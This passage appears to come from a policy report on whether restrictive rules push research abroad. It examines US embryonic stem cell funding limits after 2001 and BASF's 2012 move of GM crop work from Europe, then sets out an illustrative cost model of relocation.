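Levine also asked scientists where they would like to work (*State Stem Cell Policies and the Geographic Preferences*, 2007). States with supportive policies made up 66 percent of the choices of scientists who used hESCs or expected to, compared with 32 percent for other biomedical scientists, whose choices closely followed the distribution of NIH grants.

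But policy was seldom the main thing scientists looked for in a new job. When Levine asked laboratory heads for the single most important factor, nearly 37 percent chose a strong network of collaborators, while 15 percent chose state funding for stem cell research. Junior scientists cared most about the chance of tenure. These answers are compatible with a strong preference for California and Massachusetts, which offered stem cell scientists both favorable policies and many colleagues.

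These survey results do not measure emigration. A scientist who hoped to move from a laboratory in Michigan to one in California counted as likely to leave, and the answers about preferred states suggest that many had such a move in mind. People who say they may leave a job also sometimes stay, because no offer comes or their family does not want to go. About two-thirds of the people Levine invited did not send a usable reply, and those with a grievance about policy may have been more likely to reply. Levine surveyed people who were working in the United States in 2005, so the survey missed anyone who had emigrated in the four years after Bush's speech.

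Levine asked junior scientists where they would prefer to go if they moved, and 21 percent of those in stem cell research named another country, compared with 7 percent in other fields. He attributes the gap to the larger share of foreign-born researchers among the stem cell scientists, many of whom may have wanted to go home. That probably explains part of the gap, but 58 percent of the junior stem cell scientists were born abroad, compared with 46 percent in other fields, and that difference seems too small to triple the preference for going abroad. Only 148 people answered the question, so the true gap could be much smaller.

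### Where scientists actually moved

Scientific papers are a more direct record because they list their authors' institutions. A scientist who publishes from San Diego for two years and then from Stockholm for the next two has almost certainly moved. An analysis of MEDLINE, a database of more than 26 million records of biomedical papers, used this method to trace the moves of American life scientists between 1998 and 2008.

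The analysis divided scientists into four groups according to how exposed their work was to the rules:

- life scientists who had never mentioned stem cells in a paper or written one with anybody who had
- scientists who wrote about stem cells but not about embryos
- scientists who wrote about stem cells and embryos, but not human ones
- scientists whose titles or abstracts mentioned both stem cells and human embryos, here called the hESC group

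If federal policy drove scientists out of the country, the hESC group should have started going abroad more often after 2001, while the least exposed groups kept going abroad as often as before. For each year, the analysis estimated the probability that a scientist who moved to a new city chose one outside the United States.

From 1998 to 2002, among scientists who moved, those in the human embryonic stem cell (hESC) group were about as likely to go abroad as other life scientists. Their probability of going abroad jumped in 2003 but soon fell back, and after 2005 it tended to be lower than that of the other life scientists. The jump was not statistically significant at the usual 95 percent level, so the analysis found no conclusive evidence that the policy had increased emigration.

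The spike looks stronger when the hESC group is compared only with scientists who worked on stem cells but not embryos. This is arguably the fairer test, because the two groups had similar laboratories and careers, but the federal restriction applied only to the hESC group. In this comparison, the hESC group's moves abroad stand out in 2003, two years after the speech, which is about how long it might take to find a post abroad and settle there.

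The hESC group was small, and most scientists do not move in any given year. The spike could have come from a handful of people, who could easily have moved in the same year by coincidence. One odd year in about ten is not surprising. A small real effect and no effect would look much the same in these data.

The analysis shows no clear exodus, even though its way of identifying hESC scientists probably made emigration look more common than it was. It counted people as hESC scientists from three years before they published a paper in the field. An American who worked on mouse cells, moved to Britain in 2003 and published on human cells in 2005 would therefore count as an hESC scientist who had emigrated, but a colleague who stayed in the United States and gave up on working with human cells would never be counted.

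The results for California are firmer. Among hESC scientists who moved to a new city from outside California, about 5 percent chose a city in the state in 2003. That share rose to 12 percent by 2006, then fell back to about 7 percent, the normal level for life scientists. It hardly changed for the two least exposed groups. California's stem cell programme, which voters approved in November 2004, also seems to have encouraged hESC scientists already in the state to stay, since they became less likely to leave after the vote.

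Moves to California rose as moves abroad fell, and the analysis concludes that state programmes probably prevented an exodus. This is plausible, since Copeland and Jenkins, for example, would have accepted California's money instead of Singapore's. But moves abroad seem to have started falling very soon after 2003, and California did not make its first grants until 2006. Either the promise of money was enough to keep people in the country, or the spike in moves abroad was partly chance and would have disappeared anyway.

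### Why American output fell

American hESC research did suffer after 2001, even though few people seem to have emigrated. Furman and colleagues measured the damage by counting later citations to 16 founding hESC papers that the NIH had listed in June 2001. They sorted the citing papers by whether the main contact author worked in the United States.

Science was growing faster in other countries anyway, so a simple before-and-after count would be misleading. The study therefore compared hESC research with RNA interference, a technique for switching off genes. RNA interference also began with a 1998 breakthrough involving American scientists and attracted similar excitement, but no federal policy restricted it. The study used 51 founding papers for this field.

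The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose that American follow-up work on hESCs doubles over some period while foreign work quadruples, and that work on RNA interference, the comparison field, doubles in both places. American hESC work would then have been expected to quadruple too, so the estimated effect of the policy is a 50 percent shortfall. A "decline" in this sense can occur while the number of American papers is still rising.

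Furman and colleagues estimated that American output fell 35 to 40 percent short of the expected level overall. The shortfall was about 51 percent in 2001 and 59 percent in 2002 and 2003, then shrank to 29 percent for 2004 to 2007. By 2007, American output was no longer distinguishable from the expected level.

The figure for 2001 is puzzling because a policy announced in August can have affected few papers that year. Furman and colleagues assume that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. They suggest that the election of late 2000 had already made scientists unsure whether they would get funding, and Pedersen's cancelled application fits that explanation. Sixteen papers may also be too few to give a reliable figure for a single year. When Furman and colleagues compared hESC research with other kinds of stem cell research, only the shortfall of 2002 and 2003 stood out.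 They trust that comparison less, because scientists who could not get money for hESCs may have switched to animal or adult cells, which would have changed both fields at once.

The MEDLINE records show far too little emigration to explain the shortfall. Before 2001, American and foreign scientists cited the founding hESC papers about equally often. Each emigrant lowers the American count and raises the foreign one, so if nothing else had changed, roughly two-fifths of American hESC research would have had to move abroad to produce a gap of 59 percent. Most of the scientists who left would then have had to return by 2007, and there is no sign of that either.

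Research output can also fall without scientists leaving. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego, who studied how stem cells turn into brain cells, told Wilkie in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting his effort in the field. Work on human embryonic stem cells had to be privately funded, which meant raising money and equipping a separate laboratory with its own staff. This took time and resources from his other research. Gage stayed in San Diego, so a count of emigrants would not include this loss.

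This kind of loss may be as serious as emigration for a government that cares about its position in a field. But it is easier to reverse, because the scientists, their students and their equipment are still in the country when funding resumes.

### How private and state money filled the gap

The recovery that began in 2004 was uneven. At the 25 leading American research universities, hESC output fell in 2002 and 2003, then recovered almost completely. At other American institutions, the average shortfall was larger, about 46 percent compared with 33 percent, and output had still not fully recovered in 2007.

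Furman and colleagues attribute the difference to access to private money. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006. Cornell, Johns Hopkins, Stanford and several other institutions received pledges of more than $10 million each. Nobody has exact totals, but private funding for hESC research seems to have roughly matched public funding in the years after 2001. The federal government spent about $24 million on hESC research in 2005.

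This substitution was expensive. Scientists who used both federal grants and cell lines ineligible for federal funding had to run two physically and organisationally separate laboratories, as several Harvard professors did. A microscope bought with an NIH grant could not be used on an ineligible line, so a laboratory might need a second one for the same work. Rich universities could pay for this duplication within a few years, but poorer ones often could not. Scientists at poorer universities had the strongest reason to emigrate, but they may also have had the fewest offers from abroad.

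Working with foreign colleagues also helped. Papers that American and foreign scientists wrote together fell short of expectations in 2001 but not afterwards, while the shortfall was larger for papers with only American authors. In an international partnership, the foreign laboratory could use its own government's money to work on a new cell line while the Americans did other parts of the project.

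State governments provided a third source of money. The largest programme was California's Proposition 71, which passed with 59 percent of the vote and authorised about $3 billion. Campaigners cited Pedersen's move to Cambridge as proof that federal policy was harming the country, and Vaughan describes the threat of losing more researchers as a major reason for the measure. Pedersen's widely reported departure thus helped create funding that gave other scientists a reason to stay.

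Opponents challenged the measure in court, and the state could not sell the bonds meant to pay for it. The state treasury lent $150 million to cover part of the shortfall. Other states also acted, on a smaller scale. The figures below come from Levine's two papers and run to the end of 2006.

| State | Commitment | First grants |
|---|---|---|
| California | About $3 billion over ten years | $12.1 million, April 2006 |
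| Connecticut | $100 million over ten years | About $20 million, November 2006 |
| New Jersey | About $20 million for research and an institute, then $270 million for buildings | $5 million, December 2005 |
| Illinois | $15 million, by order of the governor | $10 million, April 2006 |

Maryland promised up to $15 million in 2006. State money cannot have started the recovery of 2004, because the first state grant came at the end of 2005. Private donors and foreign partners must have been responsible for most of the early recovery, and the states added to it later.

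The programmes did affect where people wanted to work. Levine asked scientists outside New Jersey how interested they would be in moving there, on a scale from one to ten. The average was 3.0 if the state rejected a proposed $380 million package for buildings and grants, and 6.9 if the state approved it. The respondents were judging a hypothetical offer and did not have to commit to moving, but the size of the difference suggests that a state with money could compete for these scientists.

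### Federal policy since 2009

After Obama lifted the restriction in March 2009, the NIH issued new guidelines in July and approved the first new cell lines in December. By January 2026 scientists could use federal grants to study 503 lines, up from 21 under Bush.

The change gives a rough test of how much harm the earlier policy had done. If it had driven many scientists abroad, some of them should have returned once federal money was available again. Pedersen stayed in Cambridge for nine more years. Copeland and Jenkins returned in 2011, but to a cancer research post that Texas had helped fund.

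The policy came into question again in 2025, when the NIH appeared to be ending its support for research on human fetal tissue. *NIH fetal tissue research ban unfolding; hESC work next?* (2025), a post on the stem cell blog The Niche, warned that hESC grants might follow. On 23 January 2026 the NIH stopped reviewing applications to add new hESC lines to its list while it considered whether other methods could replace the cells. The 503 approved lines remain eligible for grants (NIH, 2026). The agency noted that few people were submitting new lines and that it had last approved one in December 2023.

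The International Society for Stem Cell Research asked the NIH in April 2026 to lift the pause on the human embryonic stem cell registry. It warned of disruption to clinical research on major neurological and metabolic diseases, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*.

Like Bush's policy, the pause limits federal money to a fixed set of cell lines. But a scientist has much less reason to emigrate over it than Pedersen had in 2001. There are far more approved lines, including over 200 with mutations linked to diseases. Many laboratories have also turned to induced pluripotent stem cells, which are made by reprogramming adult cells and don't require an embryo.

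### What would settle the question

The number of scientists who left because of the policy is still unknown. The evidence rules out a mass departure, but it does not show whether five people left or fifty.

A list of names would give a better count than any of the methods used so far. It would include everyone who was running or about to start an hESC project in the United States at the beginning of 2001, whether or not they later published on the subject. Grant applications, requests for cell lines and the membership records of scientific societies could supply most of the names. Researchers would then follow each person for about ten years, noting where they worked, what they worked on, and whether they came back if they left. They would need to do the same for scientists in RNA interference as a comparison, because some people in every field move abroad for a better job or to be near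 family.

If the hESC scientists emigrated no more often than the others, the fear in 2001 that federal policy would drive them abroad was mistaken. If they emigrated more often, interviews and job records could help show whether the policy was the only reason or one of several, as it was for Copeland and Jenkins. The list should also include junior scientists, who move more than laboratory heads and whom reporters rarely notice.

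Even a complete list of scientists who left the United States would omit foreign scientists who decided not to come. The United States recruits many of its scientists from other countries, and more than half of the junior stem cell researchers in Levine's survey were born abroad. A young biologist in Seoul who chose Cambridge, England, over Boston in 2002 because of Bush's policy would have been a loss to American research. The best evidence of such losses would be records of American job and fellowship offers that foreign scientists turned down.

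## What BASF moved in 2012, and why

The job figures that BASF published the same day it decided to move to North Carolina do not quite add up, and many accounts of the move leave out the research that the company kept in Europe. The move should still be easier to measure than the departure of stem cell scientists from the United States, because a single company made the decision and published figures, while nobody has a list of the scientists who left.

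### What the company announced

BASF Plant Science, the subsidiary that develops the company's GM crops, employed about 840 people worldwide in January 2012 and had its headquarters in Limburgerhof, in south-western Germany. On 16 January, BASF announced a plan to concentrate the business on its main markets in North and South America. GMWatch, a group that campaigns against GM crops, reprinted the press release in full in *BASF moves GM division out of Europe* (2012).

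The headquarters would move to Research Triangle Park, near Raleigh, North Carolina. BASF would close two smaller sites, at Gatersleben in Germany and Svalöv in Sweden. It would also stop developing and selling every product meant only for European fields. These were the starch potatoes Amflora, Amadea and Modena, the late blight-resistant potato Fortuna, a blight-resistant starch potato, and a wheat that resists fungal disease. The company would still pursue the EU applications it had already filed, to keep its options open.

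Research would continue mainly in Raleigh, Berlin and Ghent, in Belgium. BASF promised to strengthen its Berlin and Ghent laboratories. Peter Eckes, the subsidiary's president, said that Europe was a bad place to grow GM crops but that both cities had world-class research institutes and universities.

The decision about the six crops was market withdrawal. How much relocation went with it depends on the job figures.

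| Site | Posts in January 2012 | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Limburgerhof | 157 | Keep 11, including regulatory staff for Europe |
| Gatersleben | 57 | Close |
| Svalöv | 6 | Close |

The plan affected 209 posts, 146 at Limburgerhof and 63 at the other two sites. BASF said it would transfer 123 posts to other Plant Science sites, "mainly Raleigh," and cut 78 over two years. These total 201, so eight posts are unaccounted for.

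BASF also said that Europe would lose 140 posts overall. If the company cut 78 of these, the other 62 went overseas and the remaining 61 transferred posts stayed in Europe, presumably in Berlin and Ghent. If BASF also cut the eight missing posts, only 54 went overseas. Either way, about half of the transferred posts stayed in Europe, which is hard to reconcile with "mainly Raleigh." BASF may have meant only that Raleigh would receive more posts than any other site, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

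News reports and an EU database made the move look bigger than it was. *European Vacation*, in the corporate location magazine Site Selection, first reported that all 123 posts would go to North Carolina, but further down said only most of them would. Chemistry World reported that BASF would move its biotechnology research to the United States and did not mention Berlin or Ghent. Eurofound's *BASF Plant Biotechnology, Offshoring/Delocalisation in Germany* (2012), an entry in the EU agency's database of corporate restructuring, wrongly places Raleigh in California. It also records the offshoring of up to 200 German jobs, more than three times as many as BASF's own figures imply crossed the Atlantic.

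Fran Castle, a spokeswoman for BASF Plant Science, told Site Selection that the company had not yet worked out how many employees would transfer and how many of the relocated posts would go to new hires. If a scientist stayed in Germany and BASF hired an American in Raleigh instead, the project moved without the scientist's expertise.

BASF also already had a site in North Carolina. According to BASF (2012), the site opened in 1986 and had housed the plant biotechnology business since 1998. About 200 of the subsidiary's employees already worked there, so the posts from Europe would have enlarged the group by less than a third. A month after the announcement, BASF said it would spend $33 million on new offices, laboratories and greenhouses at the site, for both plant biotechnology and insect control.

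### The Amflora potato

The best evidence that approval rules drove BASF's decision is the history of its Amflora potato. BASF had engineered the potato to produce starch richer in amylopectin, which is useful in industrial processes such as papermaking. The potato carried a marker gene that made it resistant to certain antibiotics, and opponents worried that the resistance might spread to bacteria.

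A BASF subsidiary first applied to the Swedish authorities for approval in 1996. The moratorium of the late 1990s then halted approvals, and the company filed a new application in 2003 under stricter rules (Hernández San Juan, 2015, *Judgment Commentary*). It later applied separately for use in animal feed. EFSA, the EU's food safety agency, gave favourable opinions in 2005, but the member states could not agree in committee or in the Council of Ministers.

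At that point the Commission could have approved the potato, and observers expected commercial planting to begin in 2007. Instead, the Commission asked EFSA to explain inconsistencies between the agency's opinions. In June 2009 EFSA again found no risk to health or the environment, though some of its experts dissented. The Commission approved Amflora on 2 March 2010, fourteen years after the first application.

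The requirement to prove safety caused little of the delay. EFSA gave its first favourable opinions in 2005, about two years after the application, and approval took more than four years after that. In EFSA's view, BASF had already met the burden of proof, and the company spent most of the remaining time waiting for politicians and officials to act on the result. A safety rule for AI would impose a similar burden of proof, but it would not necessarily let governments delay acting on a favourable assessment for years.

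BASF gave up on Amflora, its genetically modified potato, in January 2012, even though the EU had approved it in 2010. According to CHEManager's *Court Overturns EU Approval of BASF's GM Potato* (2013), nobody had planted it in the EU since 2011. Austria, Hungary and Luxembourg had banned its cultivation, so the approval did not open the whole European market.

Hungary had also challenged the approval in court, with support from France, Luxembourg, Austria and Poland. The EU's General Court annulled the approval on 13 December 2013 because the Commission had relied on EFSA's 2009 opinion without first showing it to the committees of national representatives. According to the court's *Judgment in Case T-240/10 Hungary v Commission* (2013), the outcome could have been substantially different if the Commission had followed the procedure. *From Procrastination to Procedural Perfectionism* (Ehnert,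 2017) points out that the judges raised this fault themselves and did not base their ruling on Hungary's arguments about safety. The judgment came almost two years after BASF withdrew Amflora, so it cannot have caused the withdrawal, but the pending case may have made further investment look riskier.

Some critics thought the potato was a poor product. In *Bye-bye BASF!*, a short article in the magazine of a German group critical of genetic engineering, Potthof says Amflora was already out of date when it reached the market and that European farmers never wanted it. The article gives no sales figures. If Amflora was out of date by 2010, the fourteen-year wait was probably part of the reason.

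### Cancelled projects and field trials

A study the Commission published in March 2003 seemed to show how the rules affected European plant research as a whole, which the case of one potato cannot do. According to the Commission's press release, reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology* (2003), large companies had relocated research, field trials and commercialisation outside the EU. Philippe Busquin, the research commissioner, said that growing scepticism was scaring companies and research centres away.

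In early 2002, the study's researchers asked companies, universities and public institutes whether they had cancelled any research and development projects on GMOs in the previous four years. The study's main figures come from the answers, which Menrad (2004) reports in *The regulatory regime and its impact on innovation activities in agro-food biotechnology*.

| Type of organisation | Respondents | Had cancelled projects |
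|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 28 | 67.5% |
| Small and medium-sized companies | 33 | 54.5% |
| University institutes | 44 | 25.0% |
| Public research institutes | 37 | 21.6% |
| All, including others | 165 | 38.8% |

A cancelled project has been abandoned, and the cancellation may be routine. Companies in every field cancel projects, and a company with fifty projects is more likely to have dropped at least one than a university institute with three. The table does not compare these results with American companies or other kinds of research, and it does not count projects that moved abroad. Klaus Menrad, one of the study's researchers, told the NZ Herald that companies would become more likely to move their research the longer the moratorium lasted. He was making a forecast, whereas the Commission's press release presented relocation as having already happened.

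Between 16 and 21 percent of respondents cited regulation, such as an unclear legal situation or demanding safety tests, and a similar share cited an uncertain market in which few people wanted GM products. Universities and public institutes tended instead to cite a lack of funding and doubts about whether the science would work, according to a *Nature Biotechnology* article reprinted in GMWatch's *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research* (2003).

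The study is also the source of a widely repeated claim that European field trials fell by 76 percent, which CORDIS's *Strong decrease in field trials with genetically modified plants in the EU* rounds to about 80 percent. In *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants*, Lheureux and Menrad (2004) explain that the figure counts notifications, which anyone who wants to plant a GM crop outdoors in the EU must first submit to the national authority. These fell from 254 in 1998 to 61 in 2001. One notification can cover several fields and several years, so older trials continued while the number of new ones fell sharply. The figure does not measure how many scientists or laboratories left.

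Field trials come under an activity rule, which applies where the work is done, so a company can avoid European restrictions by planting elsewhere. American authorisations were rising while European notifications fell, as one would expect if companies were moving trials across the Atlantic. But the two figures were counted differently, and nobody traced individual projects from one continent to the other.

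The timing of the fall in trials suggests that the moratorium mattered more than any change in public opinion. Support for GM crops dropped in almost every EU country between 1996 and 1999. Over the next three years it held steady in France and Germany and rose in nearly all the other countries, yet the number of trials kept falling. Trials began to recover around the time the moratorium ended. The European Commission's *GMO Field Trials in Europe and Worldwide* (2008) counted 56 notifications in 2002 and 111 in 2007, when about 30 were in countries that had joined the EU since 2004. The American count fell from 1,141 to 867 over the same period. Public hostility had, however, helped to bring about the moratorium.

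Comparing Spain with Germany suggests that local conditions mattered too. The European Commission counted 3,297 site-years of trials (the number of sites multiplied by the years each trial lasted) in Spain under the rules introduced in 2002, and 500 in Germany. Both countries were under the same EU approval system, so something else must explain the gap. Spanish farmers had been growing GM maize commercially since 1998, and most of the Spanish public accepted GM food. In Germany, according to Deutsche Welle, resistance to Amflora was so strong that BASF's test sites needed constant guarding.

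### Syngenta's move in 2004

Syngenta, a Swiss company, moved plant biotechnology research from Europe to North Carolina before BASF did. In the summer of 2004 it announced that it would end GM crop research at Jealott's Hill, its research centre west of London, with the loss of 130 jobs. About two-thirds of its biotechnology research was already in North Carolina (Davies, *Syngenta plans to transfer GM research to the US*). Monsanto, DuPont and Bayer had already cut back in Britain, so Syngenta was the last company with a substantial biotech crop research operation there (Hirschler 2004, *Syngenta to end biotech crop research in the UK*).

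Syngenta's spokesman said the company had to do development work in the countries where it would sell its products and register them with regulators. This helps explain how a market-access rule can affect where companies do research. Regulators want data from field trials, and a company gathers much of that data where it hopes to sell. If it expects no approvals in Europe, it has little reason to run trials there or keep the people who run them. Scientists who work only in the laboratory are less tied to the market.

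The spokesman denied that public hostility or the difficulty of running British field trials had played a significant part in the move. Michael Pragnell, Syngenta's chief executive, described it as a consolidation of four laboratories into three, two of them in Europe, and said it was not political. In the same remarks, reported in *Sygenta's Chief Executive comments on biotech foods, EU regulation* (McGill, 2004), he complained that European regulators could only advise governments, which were open to pressure from public opinion.

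Companies have reasons to slant these explanations. Syngenta still wanted European approvals and customers for its other products, so it had little to gain by attacking governments. BASF was giving up on its European crops and could be blunter. But whatever its executives said, two-thirds of Syngenta's research was already in North Carolina, which makes consolidation there plausible even without a hostile public.

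Britain lost one of Jealott's Hill's lines of research in 2004, but the site stayed open. Syngenta kept its agrochemical research there and put $15 million into a new biology facility. Baker reports in *Syngenta announces US$130m expansion to UK agricultural research centre* that the company has since announced a $130 million research centre at the site, where 800 scientists work.

### Rules, hostility or customers

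BASF gave different reasons on different occasions. According to ISAAA's *BASF European Operations to Move to U.S* (2012), Eckes blamed "the regulatory conditions" as well as the lack of acceptance that Marcinowski had named. A year later, the company dropped its EU applications for Fortuna, Amadea and Modena, citing regulatory uncertainty and the threat that activists would destroy its fields (BASF, 2013).

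Protesters destroying GM trials were a real and expensive threat. Alan Dewar, an independent entomologist, complained to Chemistry World that European judges gave inadequate sentences to those who were caught. A company can avoid this expense by planting elsewhere, which is a reason to move field trials. But BASF chose to expand a laboratory in Berlin, among the same German public.

The approval rules cannot explain why BASF strengthened Ghent and emptied Limburgerhof either, because they applied equally at both sites. They do help to explain why BASF stopped working on crops for European farmers. It had little reason to begin another fourteen-year application for a potato that several governments would ban even if it were approved.

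BASF's customers in the Americas best explain why the headquarters went to North Carolina. BASF Plant Science developed traits, such as drought tolerance, and relied on partners to bring them to market. Its most important partner was Monsanto, based in St. Louis. American regulators had just approved the first product of that partnership, a drought-tolerant corn, and Brazil had approved a BASF soybean in 2009. The company's most promising products would be grown in the United States and Brazil, so it would have had good reason to run the business from North Carolina even if Europe had approved Amflora quickly.

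However, the rules were partly responsible for the shortage of European customers. Henard, Rehder and Williams (2012) found in *Agricultural Biotechnology Annual*, a US government report, that seven EU countries had banned planting GM maize. Yet the EU was importing 32 million tonnes of soy products a year, nearly all from GM varieties, because its livestock farmers needed the protein. European farmers were willing to buy GM feed, but the farmers who bought the seed to grow it were in Argentina, Brazil and the United States.

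If approvals had been quick and the public just as hostile, BASF might well have kept selling Amflora, since factories would have bought the starch and shoppers would rarely have noticed it. BASF would probably still have moved the headquarters. Europe therefore seems to have lost some products and the related development work because of the approval rules, and the head office more because of the market.

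### What happened to the research that stayed

BASF soon cut jobs in the United States as well as Europe. In January 2013 it ended a US project on more nutritious corn, closing six field sites and eliminating about 40 posts. It put new research on fungus-resistant corn in North Carolina, but planned to build on similar soybean work at Limburgerhof. The 2012 plan had left only 11 Plant Science posts there, so either the company kept more people than planned or its crop protection division, also based there, did some of the work.

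In February 2016, BASF (2016) announced a much larger cut. It would eliminate about 350 of roughly 700 posts in plant biotechnology research and development, including 180 in Europe and 140 in North America. It kept its sites in Berlin, Limburgerhof, Ghent and North Carolina, but planned to shrink them all. The company said it was giving up projects that were technically very difficult and would need a lot more time and money, and it did not blame European regulation.

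BASF must therefore have had more than 180 plant biotechnology researchers in Europe four years after it was said to have left, about three times the number of posts that went overseas under the 2012 plan. Europe also lost more posts in this routine review than under the 2012 plan, though the review did not prompt the same claims that BASF was leaving Europe.

BASF bought seed businesses from Bayer in 2018. Later counts of its European plant scientists combine those it had kept with those it had acquired, so they are weak evidence of the 2012 decision's effects.

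### The 2018 ruling on gene editing

Warnings of an exodus returned in 2018, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the GMO rules covered gene-edited plants. Gene editing can make small, targeted changes to a plant's own DNA. European Biotechnology reported the consequences in *CJEU ruling triggers exodus of EU plant research*, but the article only partly supports its headline.

Much of its evidence is about expectations. A German group that favours agricultural biotechnology surveyed 197 European researchers, and nearly 74 percent expected the ruling to reduce funding for new breeding methods. Only 53 percent wanted the law changed, while 25 percent opposed a change because they feared that changing the law would block the technology for another 20 years.

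The companies in the article responded in different ways:

- A Dutch company, the world's largest trader in seed potatoes, said it would relocate its gene-editing research outside the EU.
- KWS, a German seed company, said it would direct its development of gene-edited products towards markets outside the EU.
- Rijk Zwaan, a Dutch vegetable breeder, said it would not use the technique to develop varieties but would keep using it in research.
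- A Belgian venture working on disease-resistant bananas for Africa lost a €1 million investment.

Only the potato company clearly planned to relocate research. Rijk Zwaan's response was closer to market withdrawal, and KWS's statement concerned product development. Moving would not have helped the banana venture, because the African farmers involved exported most of their crop to Europe and the fruit would have needed EU approval wherever it was developed. The extra cost, according to the article, was €20 million or more.

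After the ruling, the Council of the EU asked the European Commission for a study of the new techniques, due by April 2021. The law the EU passed in June 2026 largely reverses the ruling for plants with small changes, but companies cannot yet sell these plants in Europe under the new terms.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

BASF's personnel records could show what each of the 209 affected employees did and where the work went. If most of the posts moved to Raleigh were in management, field testing and registration, while gene discovery stayed in Berlin and Ghent, that would support Syngenta's account of why companies work near their customers. If laboratory projects left Europe even though scientists could have continued them in Ghent, that account would look weaker.

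BASF's internal forecasts from before January 2012 would help show how much approvals mattered to its decision. The company presumably estimated what Amflora and Fortuna would earn with and without prompt EU approval. If both estimates were low, BASF expected little demand whatever regulators did.

Seed companies from countries without a dispute over GM crops would also be a useful comparison. If they too moved their plant biotechnology closer to American farmers in these years, European rules were probably not the main reason BASF and Syngenta did so.

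The new EU law will also provide a test, because it removes most of the approval burden for some gene-edited plants without changing the attitudes of European shoppers and farmers. KWS and the Dutch potato company said publicly in 2018 that they were looking abroad because of the ruling. If they bring the work back once the law applies, that will support their explanation. If they stay away because supermarkets refuse the products, public hostility will look more important. They might also stay away despite good European sales because they have built laboratories and hired staff elsewhere. In that case, a country that relaxes its rules could not count on getting the research back.

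## What made research in these fields able to move

When deciding whether to move, researchers and companies consider how strict the rules are, how else they could respond, and what they would lose by leaving. Strictness alone therefore cannot explain why Pedersen chose Britain or why BASF kept laboratories in Europe.

### Four costs

A laboratory or company facing a restrictive rule has four options, each with a yearly cost.

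- **Complying** costs B, the burden of the rule. This includes fees and delays, and the value of any research or sales that the rule prevents.
- **Substituting at home** costs S, for example the effort of raising private money and running a second laboratory.
- **Abandoning the work** costs A, the amount by which the work was worth more than the next best project.
- **Moving** costs sB + M + L.

In the formula for the cost of moving, s is the share of the burden that the mover still bears after leaving because the rule applies to sales. It is 0 for a pure activity rule and 1 for a pure market-access rule if the mover keeps selling in the territory. M is the one-off cost of the move, spread over the years in which the mover expects to benefit. L is the yearly loss of colleagues, funders, suppliers and customers, and it is negative if the new place is better in these respects.

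The researcher or firm picks the option with the lowest cost. Compared with complying, moving saves (1 − s)B and costs M + L. If s is 1, moving saves none of the burden, so a firm will move only if it has another reason to prefer the new place.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this table are invented. They are in thousands of dollars a year for the stem cell laboratories and millions of euros a year for the seed company.

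| Case | Comply (B) | Substitute (S) | Abandon (A) | Move (sB + M + L) | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with a good foreign offer, before state funding | 450 | 600 | 400 | 0 + 100 + 200 = 300 | Move |
| The same laboratory, after state funding | 450 | 150 | 400 | 0 + 100 + 200 = 300 | Substitute |
| Laboratory with a poor foreign offer, before state funding | 450 | 600 | 400 | 0 + 100 + 350 = 450 | Abandon |
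| Seed company's potato for European farmers | 20 | Impossible | 5 | 20 + 1 + 3 = 24 | Abandon |
| Seed company's corn for American farmers | 4 | Impossible | 50 | 2 + 4 − 10 = −4 | Move |

A laboratory that complies keeps its federal grant and uses only the few eligible cell lines. The share s is 0 because the American condition does not apply to a foreign grant. Moving has a one-time cost of $1 million, which is $100,000 a year over ten years.

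The laboratory with a good foreign offer would leave without a programme like Proposition 71 but stays with one, and only S differs between the two cases. With state money available, it would emigrate only if M and L together fell below $150,000 a year. The laboratory with a poor offer differs only in L, and it gives up hESC research but stays where it is. If most American laboratories were in that position in 2002, output would have fallen while few people emigrated, which roughly matches the records.

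M also depends on how long people expect a rule to last. If the laboratory expected the restriction to end in two years, the same $1 million would come to $500,000 a year, and moving would be the most expensive option. That may be why Goldstein's forecast of an exodus depended on a long restriction.

The seed company must decide separately for each crop. For the potato, s is 1, so moving only adds to the cost. European sales would bring in just €5 million a year, so the company drops the potato, which is market withdrawal.

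European rules cost the company little on the corn. Half of the €4 million is for field trials, which it could hold elsewhere, and half is for permission to export the harvest to Europe. The company moves because it would be closer to its farmers and business partners, which makes L −10. It would move even if the EU abolished its rules. If its customers were in Europe and L were +10, moving would cost €16 million a year and the company would stay.

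L can also differ between parts of one company. A head office gains from being near its customers, while a gene-discovery laboratory may gain more from being near a university. That would explain why BASF split its business between Raleigh and its European laboratories.

### Traits that make research mobile

Six traits make moving cheaper or staying more expensive.

1. **Cheap and portable equipment** lowers M.
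2. **A few key people** can move together, which lowers M and also L, because they keep their closest colleagues.
3. **An equal or better site already open elsewhere** lowers M and L, since the mover does not have to build one.
4. **Customers outside the regulating territory** lower L and can make it negative.
5. **No substitute at home** means that S is very high or the option does not exist.
6. **A rule that stops at the border** makes s equal to 0.

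O'Brien-Udry and Pratt (2024), in *Innovation and Interdependence*, list similar conditions for regulatory arbitrage after a technological breakthrough. The breakthrough must raise the rewards of developing the technology, countries must have different rules, and researchers and firms must be free to move. They note that some technologies need so much physical capital that relocation is difficult. In an earlier version of the paper, O'Brien-Udry and Pratt (2022) put more weight on cheap tools. The gene-editing method CRISPR cut the price of one laboratory component from $1,000 to $65, so scientists in many more places could do the work. In that version, they also expected little arbitrage in technologies that concentrate work among a few participants, such as nuclear weapons.

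| Trait | Stem cell research, 2001 | BASF's plant biotechnology, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap and portable equipment | Yes: ordinary laboratory equipment, and cells that scientists can ship | Partly: seeds travel easily, greenhouses and field sites do not |
| A few key people | Yes: a laboratory head and a small team | Partly: the plan affected 209 posts |
| Site open elsewhere | For some: Britain and Singapore were recruiting well-known scientists | Yes: BASF had been in North Carolina since 1986 |
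| Customers outside the territory | Does not apply: most laboratories had funders and no customers | Yes: mainly farmers in the Americas |
| No substitute at home | True of poorer universities, but not of rich ones | Yes: money could not replace an EU approval |
| Rule stops at the border | Yes: it applied only to American federal money | For field trials, but not for sales |

By these measures, stem cell laboratories were physically easier to move than BASF's business, yet few seem to have moved. Unlike BASF, they had a substitute at home. A field's portability is therefore a poor guide to whether it will leave, unless one also knows what its researchers could do if they stayed.

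### Individuals and firms

The two cases also differ in who decided to move. Under 3 percent of the hESC researchers in the MEDLINE records worked for companies, so the stem cell case is almost entirely about university scientists deciding for themselves and their families. At BASF, a board decided for its employees.

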